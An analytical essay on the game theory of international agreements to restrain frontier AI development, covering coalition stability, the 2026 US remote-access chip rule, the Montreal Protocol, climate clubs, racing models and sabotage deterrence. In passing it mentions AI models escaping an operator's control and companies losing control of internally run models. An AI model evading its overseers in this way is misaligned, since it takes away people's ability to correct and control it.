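In a simple version of the model, ten equal countries each choose whether to restrain themselves. A country that does so loses c and gives b to every country, including itself. If k countries restrain themselves, each of them gets kb − c and every other country gets kb. With c = 1 and b = 0.3, a country that restrains itself alone gets −0.7, so no country does.

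| Countries that restrain | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 | – |

The members of an agreement decide together, and they restrain only if this leaves them better off than the 0 they would get with no restraint. This requires kb to be at least c, so k must be at least c/b, or 3.33, which means at least four members. An agreement of four is stable. If one member left, the other three would lose by restraining, so they would stop, and the country that left would get 0 instead of 0.2. An outsider that joined would get 0.5 instead of 1.2. An agreement of five is not stable, because if one member left, the other four would still gain by restraining, and the country that left would get 1.2 instead of 0.5.

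The stable coalition size is therefore the smallest whole number at or above c/b, which here is four. Each member gains 0.2, while each of the six outsiders gains 1.2. Full cooperation would give every country 2.0, but each would rather be one of the six outsiders than one of the four members.

Repeating the game does not remove the problem. The threat of endless retaliation could in theory hold all ten countries together, but such an agreement may not be self-enforcing, according to a publication by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). If one country cheats, the other nine get 1.7 each by continuing to cooperate and 0 by punishing it, so they have an incentive not to punish the cheat.

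Barrett (1999), in *A Theory of Full International Cooperation*, proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation through a self-enforcing agreement. Depending on the problem, three countries can be too many or 200 can be few enough. In the simple model with ten countries, if b (the benefit each country gets from one country's restraint) is 0.9, two countries restrain and the other eight free-ride, although full cooperation would give each country 8.0. If b is 0.11, all ten join, but each gains only 0.1. Universal membership is thus easiest to get when countries gain least from it. If each country's AI development greatly endangers all the others, we should expect few members and many free riders.

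### When two large countries are enough

Countries differ in how much AI they develop and how much they stand to lose, which helps the case for a bilateral bargain. Suppose two of the ten countries have size 3 and the other eight have size 0.5, for a combined size of 10. A larger country gives up more by restraining, protects everyone more by doing so, and has more to protect. A country that restrains then gets, per unit of its size, 0.3 times the combined size of all the countries restraining, minus 1.

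A large country that restrains alone gets 3 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.1 per unit of size. If both large countries restrain, each gets 6 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.8 per unit. Neither will leave, because the other would then stop restraining too. The small countries stay outside, where they get 1.8 per unit. In this example, two equal large countries are enough to sustain restraint if each accounts for between a sixth and a third of the total. If their shares are smaller, they need other countries to join. If their shares are larger, each would restrain even if the other did not.

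The result has two limits. An agreement between one large country and one small one is also stable, and the other large country then does better by staying out, so each power has a reason to wait for its rival to restrain itself first. Also, if developers elsewhere grow until the two powers account for only 1.5 each of the total of 10, the powers' joint restraint leaves them worse off by 0.1 per unit. How close those developers are to the frontier is disputed.

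### Catching up, moving and renting

A limit on the leaders also makes it easier for others to catch up. Suppose Washington and Beijing halted both large training runs and research into training models with less computing power. If algorithms elsewhere kept improving threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues estimate, a country with a tenth of the computing power used for the best existing model could match that model in a little over two years. It would probably take longer, because much of that progress comes from the leaders, who would have stopped.

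*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines this problem in relation to the right to withdraw. It assumes that NATO's members and China sign, while some states with much weaker but still significant AI capabilities do not. It expects the signatories to press the others to join, and considers it likely that every state able to host frontier development would sign. It keeps the outsiders in its scenario to test whether the agreement could survive their staying out.

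In the test, a state that was far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre. Signatories should be able to leave the agreement in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the paper recommends four months' notice. But if the signatories learn of the project two months after construction begins, the outsider could be ready two months before they are free to respond.

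The assumed membership also leaves out countries that matter for enforcement. Taiwan and South Korea, which make most of the world's advanced AI chips and the memory they use, do not belong to NATO. A treaty between NATO and China would need Taiwanese and South Korean help to keep chips away from outsiders.

Companies and researchers could also move to countries without a limit. There is little evidence on how many would. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which 16% of AI start-ups said they were considering halting AI development or moving abroad because of the European Union's AI Act. Considering a move is easier than making one, and a frontier company would need chips and electricity at its destination as well as staff. But a halt on research would be a much stronger reason to leave than the AI Act.

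Relocation reduces the benefit of each member's restraint. If a quarter of the development that members give up reappears elsewhere, b falls from 0.3 to 0.225 in the example with ten equal countries, and the smallest worthwhile agreement needs five members instead of four. In the example with two large countries, the bargain is no longer worthwhile if more than 44% of the development they give up reappears elsewhere.

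A company does not have to move to avoid the limit, because it can rent computing power in a country outside the agreement. This would let companies in member states break the limit while their governments appeared to keep it. Chinese companies have rented computing power abroad to get around American export controls, and in November 2026 the United States tried to stop them.

### The American rule of November 2026

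The United States barred exports of its most advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China, including their operations abroad. But The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rules did not clearly stop those companies from renting time on such chips. As sales to China fell, data centres in nearby countries bought chips and sold the computing power to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips.

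On November 16 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect three days later. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers data centres that already have the chips and later start selling computing power to such companies. Data centres that were already selling to them have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt.

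*BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (The National Law Review, 2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, the US government's measure of chip capacity. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, so a user could far exceed that limit and still fall below the rule's threshold.

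The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the end customer is. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if exporters report the shipments. Countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions, tighter licensing and sanctions on their companies. The United Arab Emirates also faces a licence requirement, and chip designers in Israel cannot qualify for the rule's "authorized" status, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

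The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. The bureau had also supported a bill that would have given it power over remote access, which suggests it thought it needed new legislation. It said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, and WilmerHale took this as a sign of disagreement within the government.

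Singapore and Malaysia chose to cooperate. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help American officials check chips used there, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, a summary of news reports. He said most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators to comply. China's foreign ministry called the restrictions economic coercion, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*.

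The harm fell largely on companies that are neither American nor Chinese. Shares in two Malaysian companies exposed to the data-centre boom, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, fell by nearly 20% in a day. Malaysia has recorded 385.7 billion ringgit (£71.5 billion) of data-centre investment since 2021. In CNA's *US chip curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, said he expected months of delays for new projects with Chinese links. He thought that telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects that wanted to own their chips would suffer too, while those renting from American cloud providers would be less affected.

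The rule shows that one power can quickly win cooperation from third countries when it controls something they need. But it would work poorly in a bargain meant to keep both powers from training forbidden models abroad, because it exempts American buyers. An American company could still train such a model in Malaysia, and Beijing would have no reason to trust a system that monitored only Chinese customers. A shared rule would have to cover both powers' companies, and the host countries would have to admit inspectors acting for both.

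### Why late joiners can ask for payment

Washington and Beijing could instead pay outsiders to join. In the example with two large countries, a small country gets 0.9 by staying out and 0.475 by joining, and would therefore need a payment of at least 0.425 to join. Its restraint is worth 0.9 to the two powers combined, so the two sides could agree on any payment between 0.425 and 0.9. The powers could bring in all eight small countries for between 3.4 and 7.2 in total. They would gain 3.8 from expanding the agreement at the lower total and nothing at the higher one.

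Waiting strengthens an outsider's position. If a country doubles in size before it negotiates, the most the two powers would give for its restraint rises from 0.9 to 1.8. A country that is catching up with a frozen frontier therefore has a reason to join late, and rewarding latecomers teaches other countries to wait. Governments that want a bargain soon could offer the best terms to early members, though refusing a dangerous latecomer would be hard.

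Paying small countries to join also weakens the original two powers' incentive to stay. Once all eight small countries have joined, the remaining members would still gain by continuing if one power left. That power would get 6.3 outside the agreement, compared with 6.0 inside it before deducting its payments. A wide agreement therefore needs some penalty for leaving other than the agreement's collapse.

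### What made the Montreal Protocol work

Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to limit CFCs. The economists Osmani and Tol note that the standard theory of self-enforcing agreements cannot explain such a large membership. So many countries joined partly because the Protocol changed what they gained by staying out.

Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect in 1989. They later extended the ban to exports and to products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. Non-members that could show they met the limits were exempt. A company that moved its CFC factory to a country outside the treaty could no longer sell to the main markets, so the ban also discouraged relocation.

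A trade ban works only if enough countries take part. Suppose that in the example with ten equal countries, trade with each other country is worth 0.2 a round, and members trade only with one another. An outsider that joins loses 0.7 before counting trade. If there are four members, joining also gains it trade worth 0.8 but loses it trade worth 1.0 with the other five outsiders, so it stays out. If there are seven members, it gains trade worth 1.4 and loses trade worth 0.4. The net trade gain of 1.0 is more than the 0.7 loss, so it joins. The remaining outsiders then join for the same reason, and nobody leaves, because a country that left would lose trade worth 1.8.

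Four founding members would each lose trade worth 1.2 by imposing this ban, more than the 0.2 they would gain from the agreement. The Protocol avoided the problem by taking effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986, had ratified it. No country had to cut itself off from the rest of the market in the hope that others would follow.

The treaty also gave developing countries ten more years to meet the limits, but China and India still refused to sign at first. Both expected to need cheap refrigeration, and richer countries had caused most of the damage. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to pay for the switch to other chemicals, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The payment worked, and the two large outsiders got better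 terms by waiting.

The trade ban also suited the CFC producers that hoped to sell substitutes, because it closed the market to competitors in non-member countries.

The Protocol may also have addressed an easier problem. American government analysts expected cuts in CFCs to benefit the United States far more than they cost, even if it acted alone, though Barrett (1999), in a separate article, listed ozone protection among problems that resemble the prisoner's dilemma in their basic form. In the simple model, a country for which b is greater than c restrains itself without a treaty. AI would be similar only for governments that think the danger to themselves outweighs everything they expect to gain from faster development.

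Trained AI models would also be harder for customs officers to find than refrigerators were, because a model can cross a border as a file. The Protocol's members considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but did not contain them, such as electronics, and decided that this was impractical. A ban on products designed with the help of a forbidden AI model would be even harder to enforce. Chips are physical goods, like refrigerators, so a trade ban on AI would probably have to target them.

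### Climate clubs and an AI club

In the basic pollution model that Barrett used, stable agreements have no more than three members, according to Eichner and Pethig in *Self-enforcing environmental agreements and international trade*. When they added trade between countries, stable agreements could be much larger. William Nordhaus, an American economist, proposed in *Climate Clubs* (2015) that governments deliberately use trade to enlarge agreements. Each club member would keep its domestic price of carbon dioxide above an agreed minimum, such as $25 a tonne, and members would put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members.

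Nordhaus tested the idea in a model that divides the world into 15 regions. Without a tariff, the only stable agreements cut emissions very little. With a minimum carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few percent brought in most or all regions. Higher carbon prices required higher tariffs, and at $100 a tonne even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region. Small trade penalties can therefore enforce a modest rule, but even larger ones may not be enough to enforce a very strict rule.

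The climate club deals with the problem of paying latecomers, because members keep access to markets that non-members lose. The penalty is also believable, since in Nordhaus's model large economies can gain from a small tariff even before counting its effect on emissions. Nordhaus acknowledged that the club would need changes in international trade law, and he assumed that non-members would not start a trade war in response.

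An AI club could offer chips, cloud computing and access to the best permitted models in exchange for restraint. These rewards are useful because members can withhold them from free riders, who would still benefit from a safer world. But refusing to sell chips costs a country more than imposing a tariff does, because it loses the sales, and companies such as Nvidia would lobby against it.

Refusing to supply a country also works only if nobody else sells a substitute. If the United States alone cuts off a country, that country can turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, though their chips are less capable. If both powers refuse, it has almost no other suppliers. This is a strong argument for starting with a bilateral agreement and then widening it. A club formed this way could rely more on pressure and less on persuasion, though many third countries fear pressure from both powers at once.

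A ban would give excluded countries a reason to build their own chip industry. Building one would take years but permanently weaken the club. The two powers would also have to treat India or Japan the same way as smaller countries, and the nuclear precedent suggests that they might not. In 2005, the United States agreed to civilian nuclear cooperation with India, which was still outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

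### What third countries want

Most governments have never had a frontier developer to restrain. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied places that have no frontier developer but some influence over AI, including the European Union, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. They say these governments share the problem of governing models built elsewhere by companies they cannot license or tax. The models' risks still reach these countries. Many of the governments care more about getting a fair share of the benefits than about reducing those risks, and their policies concentrate on access to computing power, skills, local languages and domestic industry.

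These priorities change what a bargain is worth to them. A government that expects AI to bring faster growth and better health care has a lot to lose from restraint, and one that doubts the danger sees little benefit in it. If b is 0.1 for a country instead of 0.3, the least it will accept for joining rises from 0.7 to 0.9 in the example with ten equal countries. An offer of computing power will probably persuade such a government more than the argument that a pause protects its citizens.

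A separate objection is that a freeze agreed by Washington and Beijing would be unfair, because it would keep those two countries ahead of everyone else. India rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty on similar grounds, because the treaty let five states keep weapons that it denied to the rest. Smaller countries have also had little part in writing the rules so far. Schwab and colleagues note that eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 convention on AI. Five were Latin American, the others were rich, and none came from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise found that only a few states take part continuously in the most important international work on AI governance.

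Joining the negotiations would not give these countries much power over the leading developers. Only 22% of the rules that Schwab and colleagues catalogued are in binding law, and no jurisdiction in their sample outside the European Union requires developers to have their models evaluated. Schwab and colleagues conclude that individual middle powers cannot write treaties that bind the frontier companies. These countries could still develop what such treaties need, such as shared ways to test models and report incidents.

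### Third countries as inspectors

Some third countries could be more useful as inspectors than as signatories. Tran argues that even full access to an AI model does not reliably reveal why it behaves as it does, so governments have to rely on audits, certificates and disclosure rules. Washington and Beijing cannot credibly verify each other's commitments, but a technically capable country that both trust could do part of the verification. Tran considers South Korea, Singapore and India candidates.

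Suppose, as before, that the United States and China each have a 2% chance per round of wrongly suspecting the other, so restraint lasts 25 rounds on average. If independent inspectors check every suspicion and clear three-quarters of the false ones, restraint lasts about 100 rounds. If they also clear a real offender one time in ten, the threshold for δ in the original two-player game rises from 0.50 to 0.53. Inspectors who made some mistakes would still be worth having, provided that neither side could influence which mistakes they made.

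The difficulty is that these countries may not be neutral. Tran describes how they preserve their freedom by delaying commitments and cooperating selectively with each power. A country that benefits from being courted by both sides may not want their rivalry to end. It may also depend on one of them. Singapore has the technical skill and a reputation for enforcing its laws, and American officials have already inspected chips there. But the US government decides whether Singapore's companies can buy more of those chips, and Chinese officials would have this in mind when they read an inspector's report.

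Inspectors from several countries would be harder for one power to pressure. Each government could have the right to reject a limited number of them, and the inspectors could report to both capitals at once. Almost none of the evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues studied has the power to act on what it finds. That would matter less here, because the two governments would decide how to respond. A third country that supplied inspectors would learn early about the most capable systems and gain some say in how the two powers use them. It might accept this as partial compensation for its own restraint.

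## The case that reciprocity is the wrong model

Every bargain considered so far is an exchange in which each party holds back because the others do. Several writers reject this exchange for different reasons. Some think the danger alone can make restraint worthwhile. Others want each country to make its own AI safe and only share information with its rival. Still others would rely on threats of sabotage instead of promises. Some American officials think restraint would mean giving up a lead that matters more.

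### When the danger itself is enough

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. At every moment each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. No disaster can occur while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

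A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Suppose the two firms are level and exactly at the safety threshold. If both pace, they advance at speed g without danger, and their profits grow at g(α − β). If both race, their profits grow at α − β, but disasters strike at rate λ. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to profit growth, so pacing together is better for both when λ is greater than that.

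A second cut-off applies when the rival will race whatever happens. A firm that is alone in front can remove the danger for a while by slowing to speed g. It gives up (1 − g)α in growth, because the rival's progress continues while its own slows. Slowing is worthwhile only if λ is above (1 − g)α.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. The table also uses a discount rate of 3 and a hazard that is the same at any distance above the threshold. Values are per unit of a firm's current profit.

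| Hazard λ | Both pace | Both race | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.37 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

If one unit of time is ten years, the cut-offs are risks of roughly 5% and 10% a year. They are not estimates for any real firm. When the hazard grows with distance from safety, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", which is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value. The cut-offs stay the same.

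In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects. In one example, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader is slightly ahead. If the leader expects its rival to race forever, it races at once, because that gets it 0.3448, compared with 0.3396 for pacing until the rival catches up and then racing. If the leader expects the rival to start pacing once level, it does better by slowing down.

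Retaliation adds little. Where the hazard never exceeds the upper cut-off, a threat to race forever after any breach can sustain permanent pacing only if pacing together is better for the firms than racing together. Firms that respond only to current capabilities can sustain it under the same condition. Patience also matters less than in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because the cut-offs do not depend on the discount factor when the hazard is constant.

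Even above the upper cut-off, restraint depends partly on what others do. A firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up. Firms already far beyond the safety threshold may also race, because waiting for safety to catch up would expose them to danger for too long and sacrifice too much growth. In the example, two firms that are level with each other would pause only if safety could catch up within about eight months at a hazard of 0.7, or within 22 months at a hazard of 1.2. Firms may therefore later refuse a pause they would have accepted early on.

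### Models that rivals cannot see

Companies usually have stronger models in their laboratories than on the market. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag L, during which a new model is invisible to the rival and produces neither profit nor danger. A firm that abandons restraint can then race unseen for a time L and build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds.

In the middle range, pacing can be sustained only if the lag is short enough. With the figures above and one unit of time equal to ten years, the longest such lag is about five months at a hazard of 0.55, two years at 0.7 and six years at 0.9. Above the upper cut-off, pacing can be sustained at any lag, and no threat is needed because each firm can pace regardless of what it observes. But when models are hidden, mutual racing is also a stable outcome at every level of hazard.

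Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example to outside evaluators placed inside the company. This strengthens the case for the access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026, which could shorten the lag. A company that runs a powerful model internally can lose control of it before any customer sees it, so their assumption that an unreleased model is harmless is optimistic.

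### A third player

The proofs cover two firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to the United States and China. A third firm would not necessarily raise the cut-offs. If each rival's progress separately lowers a firm's profit at rate β, three firms that all race each gain α − 2β, which is zero in the example. At any hazard above zero, they would then do better if they all paced than if they all raced, while the upper cut-off would stay at 1. The firms would have more reason to want joint restraint, but they could still get stuck in a race at any hazard between 0 and 1.

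Getting out of the race would also be harder with more firms. The danger depends only on the most capable firm, so every firm has to judge the hazard high enough to leave the race. If each has an independent 80% chance of doing so, two firms both do 64% of the time, all three of three firms 51% and all six of six firms 26%. With three firms, a leader that slows down has two rivals catching up with it. Even if one of them is willing to slow down too, the other may race past both. Gan's model of several laboratories cannot show whether more firms make the race harder to leave, because each company in it fixes its speed at the start.

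The more basic objection is that these firms slow down only if they believe in the danger. A firm that thinks the hazard is 0.3 when it is really 1.2 will race, and in the model no threat of a race will persuade it to adopt permanent pacing. Reciprocity between the states has the same weakness if one government doubts the danger, though that government can still be offered something else it wants.

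### States that fear losing control

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to a moratorium on superintelligence. Two states each choose to race or pause. A state that wins after racing has a 15% chance of losing control of what it built, and one that wins after pausing has none. Because a state that pauses can still win, pausing is closer to careful development than to a halt. If the winner keeps control, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, so the winner takes everything when W = 1. If the winner loses control, both states lose C.

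Let s = 0.85 be the safety of racing, σ the uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built at all, and P a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. Racing against a state that pauses improves the odds of winning by a factor of eᴮ, where B = (1 − s)/σ. If the rival pauses, pausing is at least as good as racing when

C ≥ W(1 − e⁻ᴮ)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1.

If the rival races, the condition is

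C ≥ sW(eᴮ − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1.

For two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each wants to pause only if the other does, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. Winning the race is worth 1 here and losing it 0, so a state will pause regardless of the other only if it thinks losing control is almost nine times as bad, compared with losing the race, as winning is good. A government that expects loss of control to mean extinction could believe this, but one that expects a serious accident probably would not.

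Smaller prizes and greater uncertainty make restraint easier. If W falls to 0.7, the thresholds drop to 0.8 and 5.9. If σ rises to 0.2 with W still at 1, they drop to 0.8 and 2.2.

A gap between the states has mixed effects. Suppose one state has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice. This leader will pause even if its rival races, provided C is above 1.4. The state that is behind will pause only if C is above 3.6, even if the leader pauses. If both put C at 2, the leader pauses and the other races. Unconditional restraint is then in the leader's interest, but the less careful state could still win, a risk that a bargain would be meant to remove.

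Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as a worse outcome than they once did. They cite the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, the safety institutes that followed, and surveys, including one in which 64% of Americans said developers should not build superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But most of the government action they list dates from 2023 and 2024, before the current American administration took office, and founding an institute is a much smaller step than giving up a race. Two of the paper's contributors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence.

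The paper treats each state as a single player that chooses once. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that elections and internal rivalries could lead a state to act against its long-term interest, and they expect additional players to shrink the range in which a moratorium is rational.

### The stag hunt

The middle case, in which each state wants to pause if the other does, is a stag hunt. The name comes from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Hunting the stag together is stable, and so is hunting rabbits separately.

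Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that global AI competition is more like a stag hunt than a race, because one country's use of an AI model does not use it up for others and so countries are not competing for a single prize. They see the stag partly as avoiding dangerous mistakes, such as overestimating the threat from the other side, and partly as shared commercial gains. They want institutions that can settle disputes, and they think middle powers such as Saudi Arabia, France and India can gain influence by combining their different strengths.

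Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. These are the payoffs of the original prisoner's dilemma, except that racing alone is worth 2 instead of 5. A state then has no reason to cheat a partner that is certain to keep its word, so punishment matters less than confidence that the other will show restraint. A state should restrain itself if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same.

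That confidence is harder to reach with more players. If one racer is enough to spoil restraint for everybody, a player in a group of three needs to think each of the others is at least 71% likely to show restraint. In a group of six, the threshold is 87%. Restraint can fail in this way even when no member wants to free-ride.

The argument depends on the claim that racing alone is worth less than shared restraint. The fact that many people can use the same model does not establish this. One side gains military superiority or market leadership at the other's expense, and a government that expects AI to deliver them will value racing alone much more highly. Babic and Wong's argument is stronger for accidents, because neither side gains from an accident that harms both.

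### Safety in parallel

One can give up on exchanging limits and still want the US and Chinese governments to talk. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, Sheehan (2026) considers binding, enforceable agreements probably impossible for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce the risks from its own systems because its national security requires it, regardless of what the other does. The most important decisions would be domestic.

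The talks would help each side do this better. American researchers have more experience testing models for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or escaping an operator's control. China has four years' experience making companies register and test their models. Because a method for testing an ability can also help create it, Sheehan would share only techniques that improve safety much more than capability. He thinks a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary.

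He doesn't ask either side to trust the other's intentions. In a long technical conversation, officials can usually tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk, which helps them predict what those counterparts will do. Without such contact, each government will assume that the other is ignoring safety altogether.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in the Brookings article *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, defend the same approach and oppose two more ambitious plans. Chris McGuire, a Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. The analyst Paul Triolo suggested a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on issues such as cyberattacks and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep chip exports and pressure on Chinese open-weight models off the agenda and concentrate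 on a short list of technical risks. They also want both sides to send technical experts. At a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical staff and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted into trade.

Their model is the 2024 commitment by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons. Each president thought the commitment was a good idea and said so at the same meeting, without making his policy depend on the other's. Trump and Xi's November 2026 understanding on military operations looks similar, as does Bessent's plan to exchange best practices for testing.

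This approach suits a world with many players. A country that acts for its own reasons cannot be cheated by a partner and needs no inspectors, and any number of other countries can join the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the bilateral talks could grow into a network of specialised regulators, though they would not give it power to make rules.

The approach cannot produce restraint that requires a country to give up more than it gains from its own restraint. Suppose a safety measure is worth 1 to the country that adopts it and 1 to its rival. If the adopter gives up 0.8, each country adopts the measure whatever the other does. If the adopter gives up 1.5, neither does, although both would gain 0.5 if both did. Sharing research can make some measures worth adopting alone, for example by reducing what a country gives up to run a test from 1.2 to 0.8. Slowing down the most capable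 systems probably requires a country to give up more than it gains by acting alone, and better tests do not reduce that sacrifice much.

Sheehan opposes trading chips for safety partly because he doubts that a government would make its systems safe as a half-hearted concession. His argument is persuasive for research, which needs commitment, but less so for limits that inspectors could measure, such as the size of a training run, because a reluctant government can comply with those as well as an enthusiastic one. Keeping chips out of the negotiations also prevents Washington from offering one of the few things Beijing openly wants from it.

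In practice, the disagreement may be about timing. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus, but admits that safety in parallel might not be enough and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. MacCarthy and Schonander would allow red lines after trust has been built gradually. Advocates of a bargain can answer that a government that waits until the need is clear may have too little time to negotiate, ratify and inspect.

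### Threatening sabotage

Rivals could also restrain each other without promises. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned an AI lead into lasting dominance. Later that year, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defended that argument against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They expect capable states to threaten sabotage against any project that seems to endanger their survival. This is called mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Barnett and Scher describe an escalation ladder that runs from cyberattacks and the corruption of models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. If the threat works, states avoid provocative projects and nobody has to carry it out.

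Sabotage has an advantage over reciprocity when there are many players. Disabling the offending project leaves the other players' restraint intact, whereas a return to racing does not. Sabotage could also stop a company that its own government had failed to control.

The threat of sabotage has to be very reliable, however. A state will start a forbidden project if its chance of escaping sabotage, multiplied by the value of success, exceeds the cost. If success is worth ten times the cost, rivals must be able to stop more than 90% of such projects. If they notice half of them and can stop 80% of those, they will stop only 40%.

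Critics doubt both parts of this calculation. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the theory's supporters admit. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, where Barnett and Scher work, objects that the red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor. It also questions whether sabotage could prevent progress and whether deterrence could stay stable with such high stakes and uncertainty. Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) cites the theory as an example of hype about AI's effect on deterrence.

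Supporters can fairly answer some of these objections by saying that, if states would threaten sabotage anyway, the useful question is how to make the threats less dangerous. Barnett and Scher note that states can get better at both monitoring rival projects and sabotaging them.

With several states, deterrence becomes both stronger and more dangerous. If three rivals each had an independent 40% chance of stopping a project, at least one would succeed 78% of the time. But each state would also be watching all the others, and any misjudgment could lead to an attack. If, as before, each state has a 2% chance per round of misjudging each of the others, the chance of at least one such error in a round rises from 4% with two states to 11% with three and 33% with five.

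Covert attacks are also harder to attribute when there are more suspects. If five states can sabotage each other, rather than two, the victim may not know whom to blame and could retaliate against the wrong one. A third country that wanted to set Washington against Beijing could try to cause that mistake.

Many of the targets would belong to companies and be in foreign countries. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Futurism's *Iran Is Bombing Data Centers in Retaliation* reported that experts thought this was the first military operation to target large American technology companies. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that the data centres were still offline in September.

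The strikes were part of a war and did not aim to stop an AI project, so they are weak evidence of whether a threat of sabotage would deter one. But they show that a state far weaker than either superpower can disable data centres for months, and that the damage spreads to other countries. According to Futurism, the attacks caused outages in online services around the world. Two host countries lost infrastructure that an American company owned. Amazon advised customers to move their work to its data centres in other regions, and a developer with computing power in several countries could move a forbidden training run in the same way.

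Private ownership also makes it unclear whom the threat should deter. A government may be unable to stop the company whose data centre a rival government threatens, and the company may not know which of its projects a foreign government regards as preparation for an attack. An owner that could lose billions of dollars' worth of equipment would have its own reason to be cautious, if it understood the warning.

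### Keeping the lead

Bessent's objection to pausing would disappear if China paused too, but Trump's wish to preserve American leadership would not. Someone who values the lead itself would refuse a limit even with perfect inspections, because limiting both sides makes the lead harder to extend.

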